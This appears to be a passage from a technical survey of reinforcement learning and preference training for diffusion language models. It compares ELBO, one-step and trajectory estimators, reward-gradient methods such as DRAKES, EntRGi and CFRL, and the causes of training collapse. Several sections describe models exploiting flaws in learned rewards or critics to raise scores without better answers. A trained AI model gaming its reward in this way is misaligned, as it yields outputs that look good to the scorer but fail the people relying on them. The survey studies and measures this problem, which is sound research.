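GRPO needs this probability under the current weights and the weights that generated the answer, and also under the reference model for its KL penalty. DPO needs it for both answers in a pair, under the trained model and the reference model.

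### Predicting every token at once

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, introduced diffu-GRPO, to their knowledge the first policy gradient method for masked diffusion language models. It blanks out the whole answer $o$, calls the denoiser once and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{|o|} \log p_\theta(o_k \mid q', \text{all blanks})$$

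Here $q'$ is the prompt $q$ with some tokens masked at random. Each update draws a new $q'$, so the model trains on a slightly different version of the same example. This let Zhao and colleagues make more updates from each batch before generating new answers. The rest is ordinary GRPO, with a clipped ratio for each token and a KL penalty, but without the division by the standard deviation.

The estimate takes little compute compared with LLaDA's own method for estimating probabilities, which uses 128 random maskings per text. It also varies little, because the only random choice is which prompt tokens to mask. But it doesn't account for how the answer's tokens depend on each other. In the example, "San" and "Francisco" each count as 0.5, so the answer gets 0.18 instead of 0.36. "In San Angeles." also gets 0.18, although an accurate model that fills one blank at a time would never write it.

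Zhao and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. With answers of 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 79.8 per cent on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K and from 6.7 to 12.9 per cent on small Sudoku puzzles. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 19.5 to 31.3 per cent. The researchers report the best of several checkpoints for the trained model, which probably overstates the gains slightly.

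### Estimating the ELBO from masked copies

The ELBO replaces the logarithm of the average over orders with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. Its usual form draws a masking level $t$. An equivalent form draws the number of masked tokens $l$, with each value from 1 to $L$ equally likely, and then masks $l$ tokens at random:

$$B_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\,\text{mask}}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

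This version varies less from draw to draw, because the number of masked tokens always matches the factor in front. Even so, two maskings of the four-token answer can give very different results:

| | Masking A | Masking B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | In San Francisco □ | In □ □ . |
| Sum of log-probabilities | log 0.9 = −0.11 | log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39 |
| Factor $L/l$ | 4 | 2 |
| Estimate of the log-probability | −0.42 | −2.77 |
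| The same as a probability | 0.66 | 0.06 |

For the same model and text, the estimated probability of the answer is ten times as high with masking A as with masking B. The true log-probability is −1.02, while the two estimates average −1.60.

Averaged over all possible maskings, the estimate here is exactly −1.02, because every order gives the same probability. If the denoiser is inconsistent, so that different orders give different probabilities, the ELBO falls below the true log-probability. For example, if half the orders gave 0.2 and the other half 0.5, the true probability would be 0.35, but the ELBO would correspond to 0.32. The ELBO is usually less biased than the one-step estimate but much noisier. Each masking requires one call to the denoiser, and Tang and colleagues note that reward training works with as few as four maskings.

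### LLaDA 1.5 and preference pairs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA 1.5*, trained LLaDA-8B with DPO by replacing each log-probability with an ELBO. For a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{sigmoid}(s), \qquad s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y^w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y^w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y^l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y^l)\big]$$

All four ELBOs are estimates, so $s$ is noisy. The noise also biases the loss, because the log-sigmoid function is curved. If the true $s$ is 0, the loss should be 0.69. If the estimate is +4 half the time and −4 the other half, the average loss is 2.02, even though the estimates average to 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected error in the loss is at most the standard deviation of $s$.

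Their method, VRPO (Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization), reduces this noise in three ways:

- **More maskings:** it uses eight for each ELBO.
- **A new masking level each time:** with $n_t$ levels and $n_y$ maskings per level, the variance of an ELBO estimate is $V_{\text{level}}/n_t + V_{\text{mask}}/(n_t n_y)$. Eight maskings at eight levels divide both terms by 8, while eight at a single level reduce only the second.
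- **The same maskings for both models:** at the start of training the two models are identical, so $B_\theta - B_{\text{ref}}$ should be zero. Shared maskings make it exactly zero. In the San Francisco example, using masking A for one model and B for the other would give a difference of 2.35.

They measured the variance of $s$ and the resulting benchmark scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a GPT-4 model to judge open-ended answers.

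| Maskings per ELBO | Shared between models | Variance of $s$ | GSM8K | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 at one level | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 at four levels | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 at eight levels | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 at four levels | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Sharing the maskings cut the variance of $s$ about a thousandfold but changed the scores very little, and the run without sharing did best on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because separate maskings expose the model to more varied data. The variance of $s$ poorly predicts how good the final model will be.

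The team trained the model on 350,000 preference pairs collected internally. About 35 per cent were creative writing, 18 per cent knowledge questions, 14 per cent maths and 5 per cent code. The team used reward models to select good samples and replaced some of the preferred answers with the outputs of state-of-the-art language models. Training made one pass over the data with β = 0.2 and a small amount of the ordinary denoising loss for stability. It took about 405 H100 GPU-hours, less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

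| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA with plain DPO | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP (code) | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |

LLaDA 1.5 gained 4.7 points on GSM8K, 4.0 on IFEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Plain DPO didn't share maskings and used only one, so it also had an eighth of the computation. The average gains over three training runs with different random seeds were smaller, 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on IFEval.

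The gains also depend on the decoder. The table shows each model's score with its best decoder for each benchmark. LLaDA 1.5 did best on IFEval when it generated text block by block from left to right. With low-confidence remasking, which resets the tokens the model is least certain about to blanks, it scored 60.1, below the original model's 62.2.

The results also depend on the training data. When Zhu and colleagues used a public set of 10,000 maths preference pairs instead, VRPO raised the GSM8K score only from 78.6 to 78.8, while plain DPO lowered it to 77.1. Part of LLaDA 1.5's improvement may therefore come from imitating the stronger models that wrote some of the preferred answers.

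### Using the ELBO in GRPO

GRPO normally has a probability ratio for every token, and UniGRPO tries to keep it that way. As Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, describe it, UniGRPO uses each token's contribution to the ELBO as that token's log-probability:

$$B_\theta^k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}[x_t^k \text{ is a mask}]\,\log p_\theta(x^k \mid x_t)\right]$$

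(UniGRPO itself leaves out the factor $1/t$.) Unlike the one-step estimate, this estimate takes the rest of the answer into account. But only the sum over all the tokens is a bound on a log-probability. In the San Francisco example, "San" and "Francisco" contribute −0.35 each, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, but the denoiser only gives either word a probability of 0.5 or 1.

Ou and colleagues' own method, ESPO (ELBO-based Sequence-level Policy Optimization), treats the whole answer as a single action with one ratio:

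$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{B_\theta(x) - B_{\text{old}}(x)}{L}\right)$$

Without the division by $L$, the ratio would be useless for long answers. If an update raises the ELBO of a 256-token answer by 0.05 per token, the undivided ratio is $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000. Dividing by $L$ reduces it to 1.05, but $\rho$ then estimates the average ratio per token instead of the ratio of the two probabilities.

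The KL penalty has the same problem with large exponents. In Flow-GRPO the penalty has an exact formula for each step, but for a diffusion language model it has to be estimated from the ELBOs. GRPO often uses an estimator that contains $\exp(B_{\text{ref}} - B_\theta)$. If an answer's ELBO is 10 lower under the trained model than under the reference model, that estimator gives about 22,000. ESPO uses $\frac{1}{2}(B_\theta - B_{\text{ref}})^2$ instead, which gives 50.

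Ou and colleagues compared ESPO with diffu-GRPO on LLaDA-8B. The scores are averages over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Task | LLaDA | diffu-GRPO | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 81.0 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 86.0 |

The difference is very large on the puzzles but small in maths. This is consistent with the weakness of the one-step estimate, since every number in a Sudoku grid depends on the others. In a Sudoku ablation, the ELBO worked well only with a single ratio for the whole answer, and the token-by-token version eventually collapsed.

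Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.1 with a related method, EBPO, which calculates the ELBO block by block. It processes all of a text's blocks in parallel, with one model call per masking level, which makes training on long texts practical.

Other methods train the denoiser directly on masked copies of finished answers, without using the ratio. DMPO (Zhu, Guo and colleagues) uses the ordinary denoising loss but weights each answer so that the model moves towards the tilted distribution. GDSD (Tang and colleagues) shifts the old denoiser's log-probabilities in proportion to the answer's advantage, then trains the new denoiser to match the shifted values.

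### Following the steps that wrote the text

An alternative to estimating the probability of a text is to calculate the probability of the trajectory that produced it, as DDPO does for images. The decoder's choice of positions is part of that probability, but it has no useful derivative. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, therefore treat the positions as fixed and keep only the part of each step's log-probability that comes from the tokens:

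$$\sum_{i \in U_t} \log p_\theta(x_{t,i} \mid x_{t+1})$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the text before the step, $x_t$ is the text after it, and $U_t$ is the set of positions that the decoder fills. They argue that little is lost, because making a token more probable also makes the decoder more likely to choose its position.

The probability of a trajectory depends on the steps the decoder actually took. If it filled in "San" and "Francisco" in the same step, the tokens had a probability of 0.18 along that trajectory, and there was a real risk of producing "San Angeles". The ELBO would still correspond to a probability of 0.36.

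The drawback is that this takes a lot of compute, because each step needs its own call to the denoiser and a text typically takes between 100 and 1,000 steps. It is practical for DDPO because image models are far smaller. To reduce the compute, Kunde and colleagues' method, EGSPO, trains only on the steps where the model's predictions have the highest entropy. A variant also gives each step its own advantage by filling all the remaining blanks at once, scoring that rough answer, and subtracting the score from the final reward.

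*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with TraceRL, which trains the model on the trajectories it follows when generating text. To make training more stable, TraceRL adds a value model, a second diffusion network that predicts the reward from unfinished text. The resulting model, TraDo-8B, scored 4.5 per cent higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an autoregressive model of similar size, on a set of competition problems called MATH500.

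Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *dTRPO*, brought trajectories to DPO and cut the cost to one call per answer and model. DPO needs only the ratio between two models, and if both follow the same unmasking schedule, the schedule's own probabilities cancel. Only the newly filled tokens remain. dTRPO then samples a single step from each block and multiplies it by the number of steps in the block, $T_B$:

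$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \approx \sum_{\text{blocks } s} T_B \sum_{i \in U_s} \log\frac{p_\theta(x_i \mid x_s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid x_s)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $x_s$ is the partly masked text at the sampled step, and $U_s$ contains the positions filled at that step. A special attention pattern lets one call process every block at once, with each block partly masked and the blocks before it complete. dTRPO needs four calls per preference pair, compared with 32 for VRPO with eight maskings, although each dTRPO call handles a longer sequence.

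For a given trajectory, this estimate is right on average. Its variance grows with $T_B^2$, so it suits models with short blocks. But answers in a preference dataset have no trajectory, since people or other models wrote them. dTRPO constructs one by masking the answer and selecting the tokens that the model is most confident about. Strictly, selecting tokens by confidence breaks an assumption in the proof, but Zhang and colleagues found only small differences when they selected tokens at random.

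| Substitute | Bias | Variance | Denoiser calls per answer and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate (diffu-GRPO) | Large, ignores links between tokens | Low | 1 |
| ELBO (LLaDA 1.5, UniGRPO, ESPO) | Smaller, but assumes random masks instead of the real decoder | High with few maskings | 1 per masking |
| Trajectory (TraceRL, EGSPO) | Small if all steps count, mainly from ignoring the choice of positions | None from masking, some from selecting steps | 1 per step used |
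| Sampled trajectory (dTRPO) | Depends on how realistic the invented trajectory is | Grows with the square of the steps per block | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues also compared three of these substitutes in DPO on the same 500,000 preference pairs. They started from Fast-dLLM-v2, a block diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval+ | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 |
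|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 1.3 |
| One-step estimate | 85.4 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 65.6 | 6.0 |
| VRPO | 83.2 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 7.3 |
| dTRPO | 86.0 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 7.4 |

The one-step estimate worked well except on code, where it lowered the score by more than 7 points. It may do less harm here than in diffu-GRPO because it works on blocks of only 32 tokens, with the earlier blocks visible.

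### Which rewards developers use

Most of this research uses verifiable rewards. Zhao et al. and Ou et al. trained a separate model for each task, such as GSM8K or Sudoku. *LLaDA 1.5* observes that most reward training for these models focuses on maths and code, leaving general alignment underexplored.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MRO*, combined a verifiable reward with two scores from neural networks. They wanted to discourage tokens that don't fit together, such as "San Angeles". Their rewards are:

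- **Token verification:** the model masks each new token again, one at a time, and the reward is the average probability it gives to the original token. If all four tokens came from one step, "In San Francisco." would earn (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.925, while "In San Angeles." would earn 0.425.
- **Perplexity:** an autoregressive model measures how surprising the text is, and less surprising text earns more, up to a limit.
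- **Format and correctness:** the finished answer earns 2 points if it is correct and properly formatted, 1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise.

Hu and colleagues apply the token verification and perplexity rewards during denoising, computing them once per group of steps to save time and reduce noise. These rewards can be used for reinforcement learning, for choosing between candidates during generation, or for rejection sampling, in which the model trains on its own best-scoring outputs. Rejection sampling with four candidates raised LLaDA's accuracy from 79.4 to 82.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 11.2 to 17.2 per cent on Sudoku.

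It is harder to tell how much the extra rewards contributed. When Hu and colleagues used the rewards only to choose between candidates, the MATH500 score rose from 33.2 to 36.0, but choosing by the model's own confidence gave 35.2. The rewards made more difference on GPQA, where choosing by reward gave 34.6, compared with 30.6 for confidence and 29.2 for ordinary decoding.

Neither of MRO's neural scores measures what people prefer. Human-preference rewards are used mainly in DPO. For LLaDA 1.5, reward models helped to select the data but were not used during training. The model therefore couldn't find new outputs that the reward models wrongly score highly, as image models do when they are trained on scores for their own samples. Results from LLaDA 1.5 and dTRPO give little indication of how a diffusion language model would behave if it were trained on scores for its own samples.

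### The matching image methods

| Image method | Text counterpart | What differs in text |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | TraceRL, EGSPO | The decoder also chooses positions, and each step costs much more |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | diffu-GRPO, UniGRPO, ESPO | A one-step estimate or an ELBO replaces the exact step probabilities |
| DenseGRPO | EGSPO with an advantage for each step | A rough completion of the text replaces the predicted clean image |
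| Diffusion-DPO | LLaDA 1.5 (VRPO) | Prediction errors on masked tokens replace errors in predicted noise |
| D3PO | dTRPO | The answers come from a dataset, so the method has to invent their trajectories |
| Reward-weighted regression, DiffusionNFT | DMPO, GDSD | Masks replace Gaussian noise |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scoring images | MRO with rejection sampling | The score also covers unfinished text |

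Of the image and language methods, Diffusion-DPO and LLaDA 1.5 are the most alike. Diffusion-DPO gives the same noisy images to the model being trained and the reference model. Sharing noisy inputs in this way is one of the three improvements in VRPO, the method LLaDA 1.5 introduces, but it was already standard for images.

The table leaves out ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp because they need a gradient from the reward to the model's weights, and that gradient can't pass through the choice of a token.

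## Can reward gradients be passed through generated text?

Reward gradients can pass through generated text only approximately, because choosing a token has no derivative. Researchers approximate the gradient by using a blend of tokens in place of a single choice, or by keeping the text in a continuous form until the end of generation. Both approaches can lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward that sampling alone would be unlikely to find.

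### Replacing a word with a blend

Suppose a model completes "The film was □" by sampling from three words: "great" with probability 0.5, "good" with 0.3 and "bad" with 0.2. Raising the probability of "great" to 0.501 almost never changes which word the sampler draws, so the reward stays the same and its derivative is zero. When the word does change, the reward jumps, and its derivative is undefined at that point.

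The Gumbel-softmax trick, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) describe in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, starts by rewriting the draw. For each word $k$, the sampler draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1, computes $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, and picks the word with the largest $\log p_k + g_k$. This selects each word with exactly its probability $p_k$, but the randomness no longer depends on the model. The remaining obstacle is picking the largest value, so the trick replaces that with a softmax:

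$$w_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and the next network receives the weighted average of the words' embeddings (the vectors that represent them). If the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the ordinary sampler picks "good". At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the blend is 34 per cent "great", 51 per cent "good" and 15 per cent "bad". At $\tau = 0.1$, it is 98 per cent "good". A low temperature usually brings the blend close to a single word, but the gradient is then tiny. If two words almost tie, the gradient is very large.

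The trouble is that reward models learn from real words. Suppose a reward model scores the sentence as

$$\tilde R = 0.6\,w_{\text{great}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{good}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{bad}} + 2\,w_{\text{great}}\,w_{\text{good}}$$

For a real word, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the last term is zero and no example in the training data could have corrected that term.

| Input | Score of the input | Average score of words drawn with those weights |
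|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The blend at τ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The blend at τ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Half "great", half "good" | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Following the gradient moves the output away from the best word, "great", and towards a blend of words that scores higher than any single word. This blend disappears when the decoder picks a word, whereas an adversarial pattern in an image stays in the finished picture. The reader would see an ordinary sentence, and the exploit would show up only as a gap between the training score and the score of the finished text. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), which trained networks to send each other messages, noted that real-valued messages can carry much more information than discrete words.

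A variant called the straight-through estimator scores the real word but uses the blend's derivative for the update. This makes the score correct, but the gradient may still be wrong. If the sampler picks "great", the derivative of the formula above is 0.6 for "great" and 2.5 for "good". These values imply that switching to "good" would raise the score by 1.9, so the update favours "good", but the switch would actually lower the score by 0.1.

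### Steering large masked models with reward gradients

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, EntRGi, gives the reward model an input between the blend and the sampled word. The input is mostly the blend where the denoiser is confident, since the blend is already close to a real word there, and mostly the sampled word where the denoiser is uncertain.

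At each denoising step, EntRGi adjusts the token probabilities with a few gradient steps on the reward and then fills in a token. The model's weights stay fixed. On one set of chat prompts, the best of four answers from Dream-7B averaged a reward of 3.91 with this guidance and 2.99 without it. The score from a separate 72-billion-parameter judge rose from 4.15 to 4.25 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Tejaswi and colleagues report that the judge's score collapses beyond four gradient steps per token, which they interpret as overoptimization. The raw scores show a milder decline. On the benchmark with the clearest drop, going from four steps to five lowered the judge's score from 4.12 to 4.03, averaged over three reward models. The average reward fell slightly too, so the decline could also be a step size problem.

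They also developed a training method, RGRL, which generates answers with guidance and then trains the model to make those answers more likely. The reward's gradient therefore affects the weights only through the training texts. Training Dream-7B this way raised the reward by up to 0.90 more than diffu-GRPO did. Since they scored the trained models only on the training reward, the results don't show whether the answers improved.

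### DRAKES: gradients through a masked model

The closest counterpart to DRaFT is DRAKES, a method that Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*. They tested it mainly on masked diffusion models of DNA and proteins. One update works as follows:

1. Start with a fully masked sequence.
2. At each denoising step, use Gumbel-softmax to produce a blend at every position, and pass the blends to the next step.
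3. At the last step, use the straight-through estimator so that the reward model receives a real sequence.
4. Subtract a KL penalty, computed along the whole trajectory.
5. Send the gradient back through the blends to the weights.

The theoretical optimum is the tilted distribution, but in practice the gradient passes through only part of the trajectory, such as 50 of the 128 steps for DNA.

#### DNA

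The DNA model generates enhancers for a line of human liver cells. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and the generated ones are 200 letters long. Wang and colleagues trained two networks to predict activity, each on data from half of the chromosomes. One provided the reward and the other a held-out check. They also used an independent classifier that predicts whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers should be. Two further scores compare the three-letter patterns and protein-binding sites in the generated sequences with those in the most active natural ones.

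| Model | Held-out activity | Predicted accessible | Match in three-letter patterns | Match in binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| DRAKES without a KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DRAKES with a KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Removing the penalty raised the held-out activity but made every other score worse. The sequences also became less likely under the original model. Wang and colleagues think the held-out network did not detect the problem because different chromosomes contain similar regions, so splitting the data by chromosome did not make the two predictors independent. A held-out reward model for text could fail in the same way if it was trained on comparisons similar to those used to train the reward model being optimized.

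With the penalty in place, shortening the backward pass from 50 steps to 25 raised activity to 6.17 but lowered the match in three-letter patterns to 0.57. Lengthening it to 75 steps lowered activity to 4.61 and the match to 0.24. DRaFT's reward also rose faster with short backward passes, so sending gradients through many steps seems to be difficult in masked models too.

#### Proteins

The protein model receives a three-dimensional shape and generates a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. The reward is the protein's predicted stability. Wang and colleagues checked the shape with ESMFold, a separate network that predicts how a chain folds.

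| Measure | Original | DRAKES without a KL penalty | DRAKES with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward (median) | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Held-out stability (median) | −0.54 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Predicted to be stable | 36.6% | 100.0% | 86.4% |
| Predicted to fold into the requested shape | 90.9% | 34.1% | 91.8% |
| Both | 34.4% | 34.1% | 78.6% |
| Diversity (sequence entropy) | 34.7 | 25.7 | 33.3 |

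Without the penalty, every protein passed the stability check, but two thirds had the wrong shape. Similarly, the image models drew the right objects but lost the background. In both cases, the reward did not measure what got worse. The penalty preserved both shape and diversity and lowered the reward only slightly. These results are all computer predictions, though, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

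#### From proteins to language

DRAKES shows that masking does not protect a model from overoptimization by reward gradients, but it is weaker evidence of how severe the problem would be in language. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 amino acids, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens, which allows far more blends at each position. The rewards also differ, because stability is a physical quantity that a laboratory could measure, whereas a preference model for text predicts human opinion and could reward flattery or length, which have no equivalent in a protein.

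Wang and colleagues ran one small test on text. They trained a masked language model with about 130 million parameters to write 20 tokens at a time, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. After 100 updates, the average score had risen from 7.00 to 10.04, where higher means less toxic. They did not check whether the text was still fluent or varied, and they give no results without the penalty. The test shows that reward gradients can train a masked language model, but it does not show how they affect the quality of its text.

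### The case for policy gradients

Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, argue for avoiding the reward's gradient because DRAKES needs a differentiable reward and a lot of memory on large models. Their policy gradient method, SEPO, scores finished sequences rather than blends of tokens. It uses each score to change the predicted probabilities of sequences that differ from the sample by one token, and clips large changes as GRPO does. It needs extra sampling to estimate how likely those neighbouring sequences are.

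On the DNA task, SEPO reached a held-out activity of 7.55, with 99.5 per cent of sequences predicted to be accessible. Its match with natural three-letter patterns was 0.50, compared with 0.89 for DRAKES with its penalty and 0.31 without it. GLID²E, another method that doesn't use reward gradients, had an activity of 7.35 and a match of 0.49. Both methods reached higher activity than unpenalized DRAKES while staying closer to natural patterns. This fits the suspicion that reward gradients lead to less natural outputs, but the algorithms differ in too many ways to be sure. The results also show that policy gradients can move far from natural sequences. Zekri and Boullé consider the pattern score less important because it measures surface similarity rather than function.

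They also used SEPO to train a small diffusion language model on a reward model of human preferences. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the trained versions' answers to 153 prompts beat the original model's in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. Later work has applied policy gradients to larger models. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) raised LLaDA-8B's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 34.8 to 66.2 per cent without a differentiable reward.

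### Models that keep the text continuous

In a continuous diffusion language model, gradients pass through the denoising steps as they do in an image model. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses these gradients to train ELF-B, a model with 105 million parameters.

The final conversion to words still blocks the gradient, and their reward, a program that checks the answer, is not differentiable either. They therefore trained a critic to predict from the partly denoised embeddings whether the answer would be correct. Each update runs the sampler to a random intermediate step, calls the denoiser once, and changes the weights to raise the critic's prediction. The critic then trains on new answers checked by the program.

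The method, CFRL, worked much better than a policy gradient on the same model. In Game24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, CFRL raised accuracy from 44.0 to 58.2 per cent, while the policy gradient raised it to 47.4. Han and colleagues also tested how consistent the two gradients were before any training, by splitting the sampled answers into two halves and checking whether both halves gave the same direction. The critic's gradient was consistent with 256 or more answers, while the policy gradient was indistinguishable from noise even with 2,048.

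The same strong signal can also train the model to exploit the critic's mistakes. When Han and colleagues stopped updating the critic during training, accuracy peaked at 49.3 per cent and then fell to 0.5 per cent, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100 per cent. This is the clearest case of a language model finding an exploit through gradients. The model was exploiting the critic and not the program, which kept marking its answers as incorrect.

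A reward model of human preferences usually stays fixed during training, as that critic did. Keeping it up to date would require people to judge new answers throughout the run, whereas checking answers with a program takes almost no effort. Han and colleagues did not test learned rewards, so the comparison with their critic is an inference. A reward model that scores finished text might also be harder to exploit than a critic that scores noisy embeddings.

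Other continuous and one-step designs also allow reward gradients. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) describes steering generation by predicting the final output from an intermediate state and following the reward's gradient. That output is nearly a set of real words, which should reduce the problem with blends. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) gives a procedure for fine-tuning a one-step generator through blended tokens, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *LaDi-RL* (2026) uses diffusion to generate reasoning as continuous vectors, but averages its reward over several texts decoded from the same vectors. This makes it harder to earn reward with vectors that don't decode into good answers.

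### Which designs are exposed

A diffusion language model's risk of reward overoptimization depends more on whether training or generation follows the gradient of a learned reward score than on whether the model uses masks or continuous vectors.

| Design | Where the gradient of the score goes | Evidence of exploits found by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Masked models with policy gradients or DPO (ESPO, SEPO, LLaDA 1.5) | Nowhere | None possible by this route |
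| Masked models with blended tokens (DRAKES) | Through the denoising steps to the weights | Clear in DNA and proteins, untested in language |
| Guided generation (EntRGi) | To the token probabilities | A small decline with many gradient steps |
| Training on guided text (RGRL) | To the training texts, but not the weights | Unknown, since only the training reward was measured |
| Continuous models with a critic (CFRL) | Through one denoising step to the weights | Severe when the critic is not updated |

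Reward training of large masked models, including LLaDA2.1, mostly belongs in the first row. These models can still exploit a flawed reward, but training can reinforce an exploit only after it appears in a sampled text.

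## What has gone wrong so far in reward training of diffusion language models?

Training collapse, in which the training reward itself falls, is the best-documented failure in reward training of diffusion language models. Overoptimization is far less documented, partly because researchers usually train large masked models on verifiable rewards rather than learned scores. The evidence on diversity loss is indirect because it comes from comparisons of decoding orders and from a hybrid of diffusion and autoregressive generation.

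### Training collapse: noisy ratios that escape the clip

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, applied ordinary GRPO to all the weights of a diffusion language model and saw the reward collapse abruptly after about 300 steps. They traced the collapse to the probability ratio, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since the model generated it. For a masked model, this ratio has to come from two ELBO estimates:

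$$\hat\rho = e^{\hat B_\theta - \hat B_{\text{old}}} = e^{\Delta B}\, e^{\Delta\eta}$$

Here $\Delta B$ is the real change in the answer's ELBO, and $\Delta\eta$ is the difference between the two estimation errors. Errors that are symmetric before the exponential become very lopsided after it. Suppose the model hasn't changed, and $\Delta\eta$ is +5 or −5 with equal probability. The ratio should be 1, but the estimates are 148 and 0.007, which average 74. Zhong and colleagues report ratios as high as about 100,000 for a single answer.

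GRPO's clip should stop such values from causing huge updates, but it doesn't when the advantage is negative. The objective uses the smaller of $\hat\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\hat\rho)A$, where $A$ is the advantage. Suppose the ratio is 100 and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage is +1, the two products are 100 and 1.2, so the objective uses the clipped value. If the advantage is −1, they are −100 and −1.2, so the objective uses the unclipped value, and the update is about 100 times its normal size.

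In an autoregressive model, this gap is useful. A ratio of 100 means that a bad answer has become 100 times as likely, and a large correction makes it less likely again. In a masked model, the same ratio may come entirely from the choice of masks. In the San Francisco example, scoring the new weights with masking A and the old weights with masking B would give a ratio of about 10 even if the weights had not changed.

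Many methods avoid that particular error by scoring both sets of weights on the same masked copies, as Tang and colleagues note. The errors then cancel while the weights are nearly equal, but stop cancelling as the weights move apart. This fits the loop that Zhong and colleagues describe:

1. Noise produces an extreme ratio for an answer with a negative advantage.
2. The unclipped ratio causes a gradient spike, which moves the model far from the one that generated the answers.
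3. The larger difference between the two models makes extreme ratios more common, and the next spike more likely.

If the noise in the ratio's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, it pushes the ratio above 100 about once in 900 answers, even with no real change in the model. If the answer's ELBO has already risen by 2, this happens about once in 24 answers. Zhong and colleagues prove that one spike can make the next more likely in this way, but their proof assumes, among other things, that one bad answer dominates the update. The proof shows that this loop is possible, but doesn't establish that it caused every collapse.

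Their remedy, StableDRL, clips the ratio whatever the sign of the advantage. It also divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the number of answers $G$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{G} \text{clip}(\hat\rho_j)\,A_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} \text{clip}(\hat\rho_j)}$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of answer $j$'s estimated log-probability. The result is a weighted average, so it can't be larger than the largest single term. Without the second change, a group in which every ratio happened to be 5 would produce an update five times as large as a group in which every ratio was 1.

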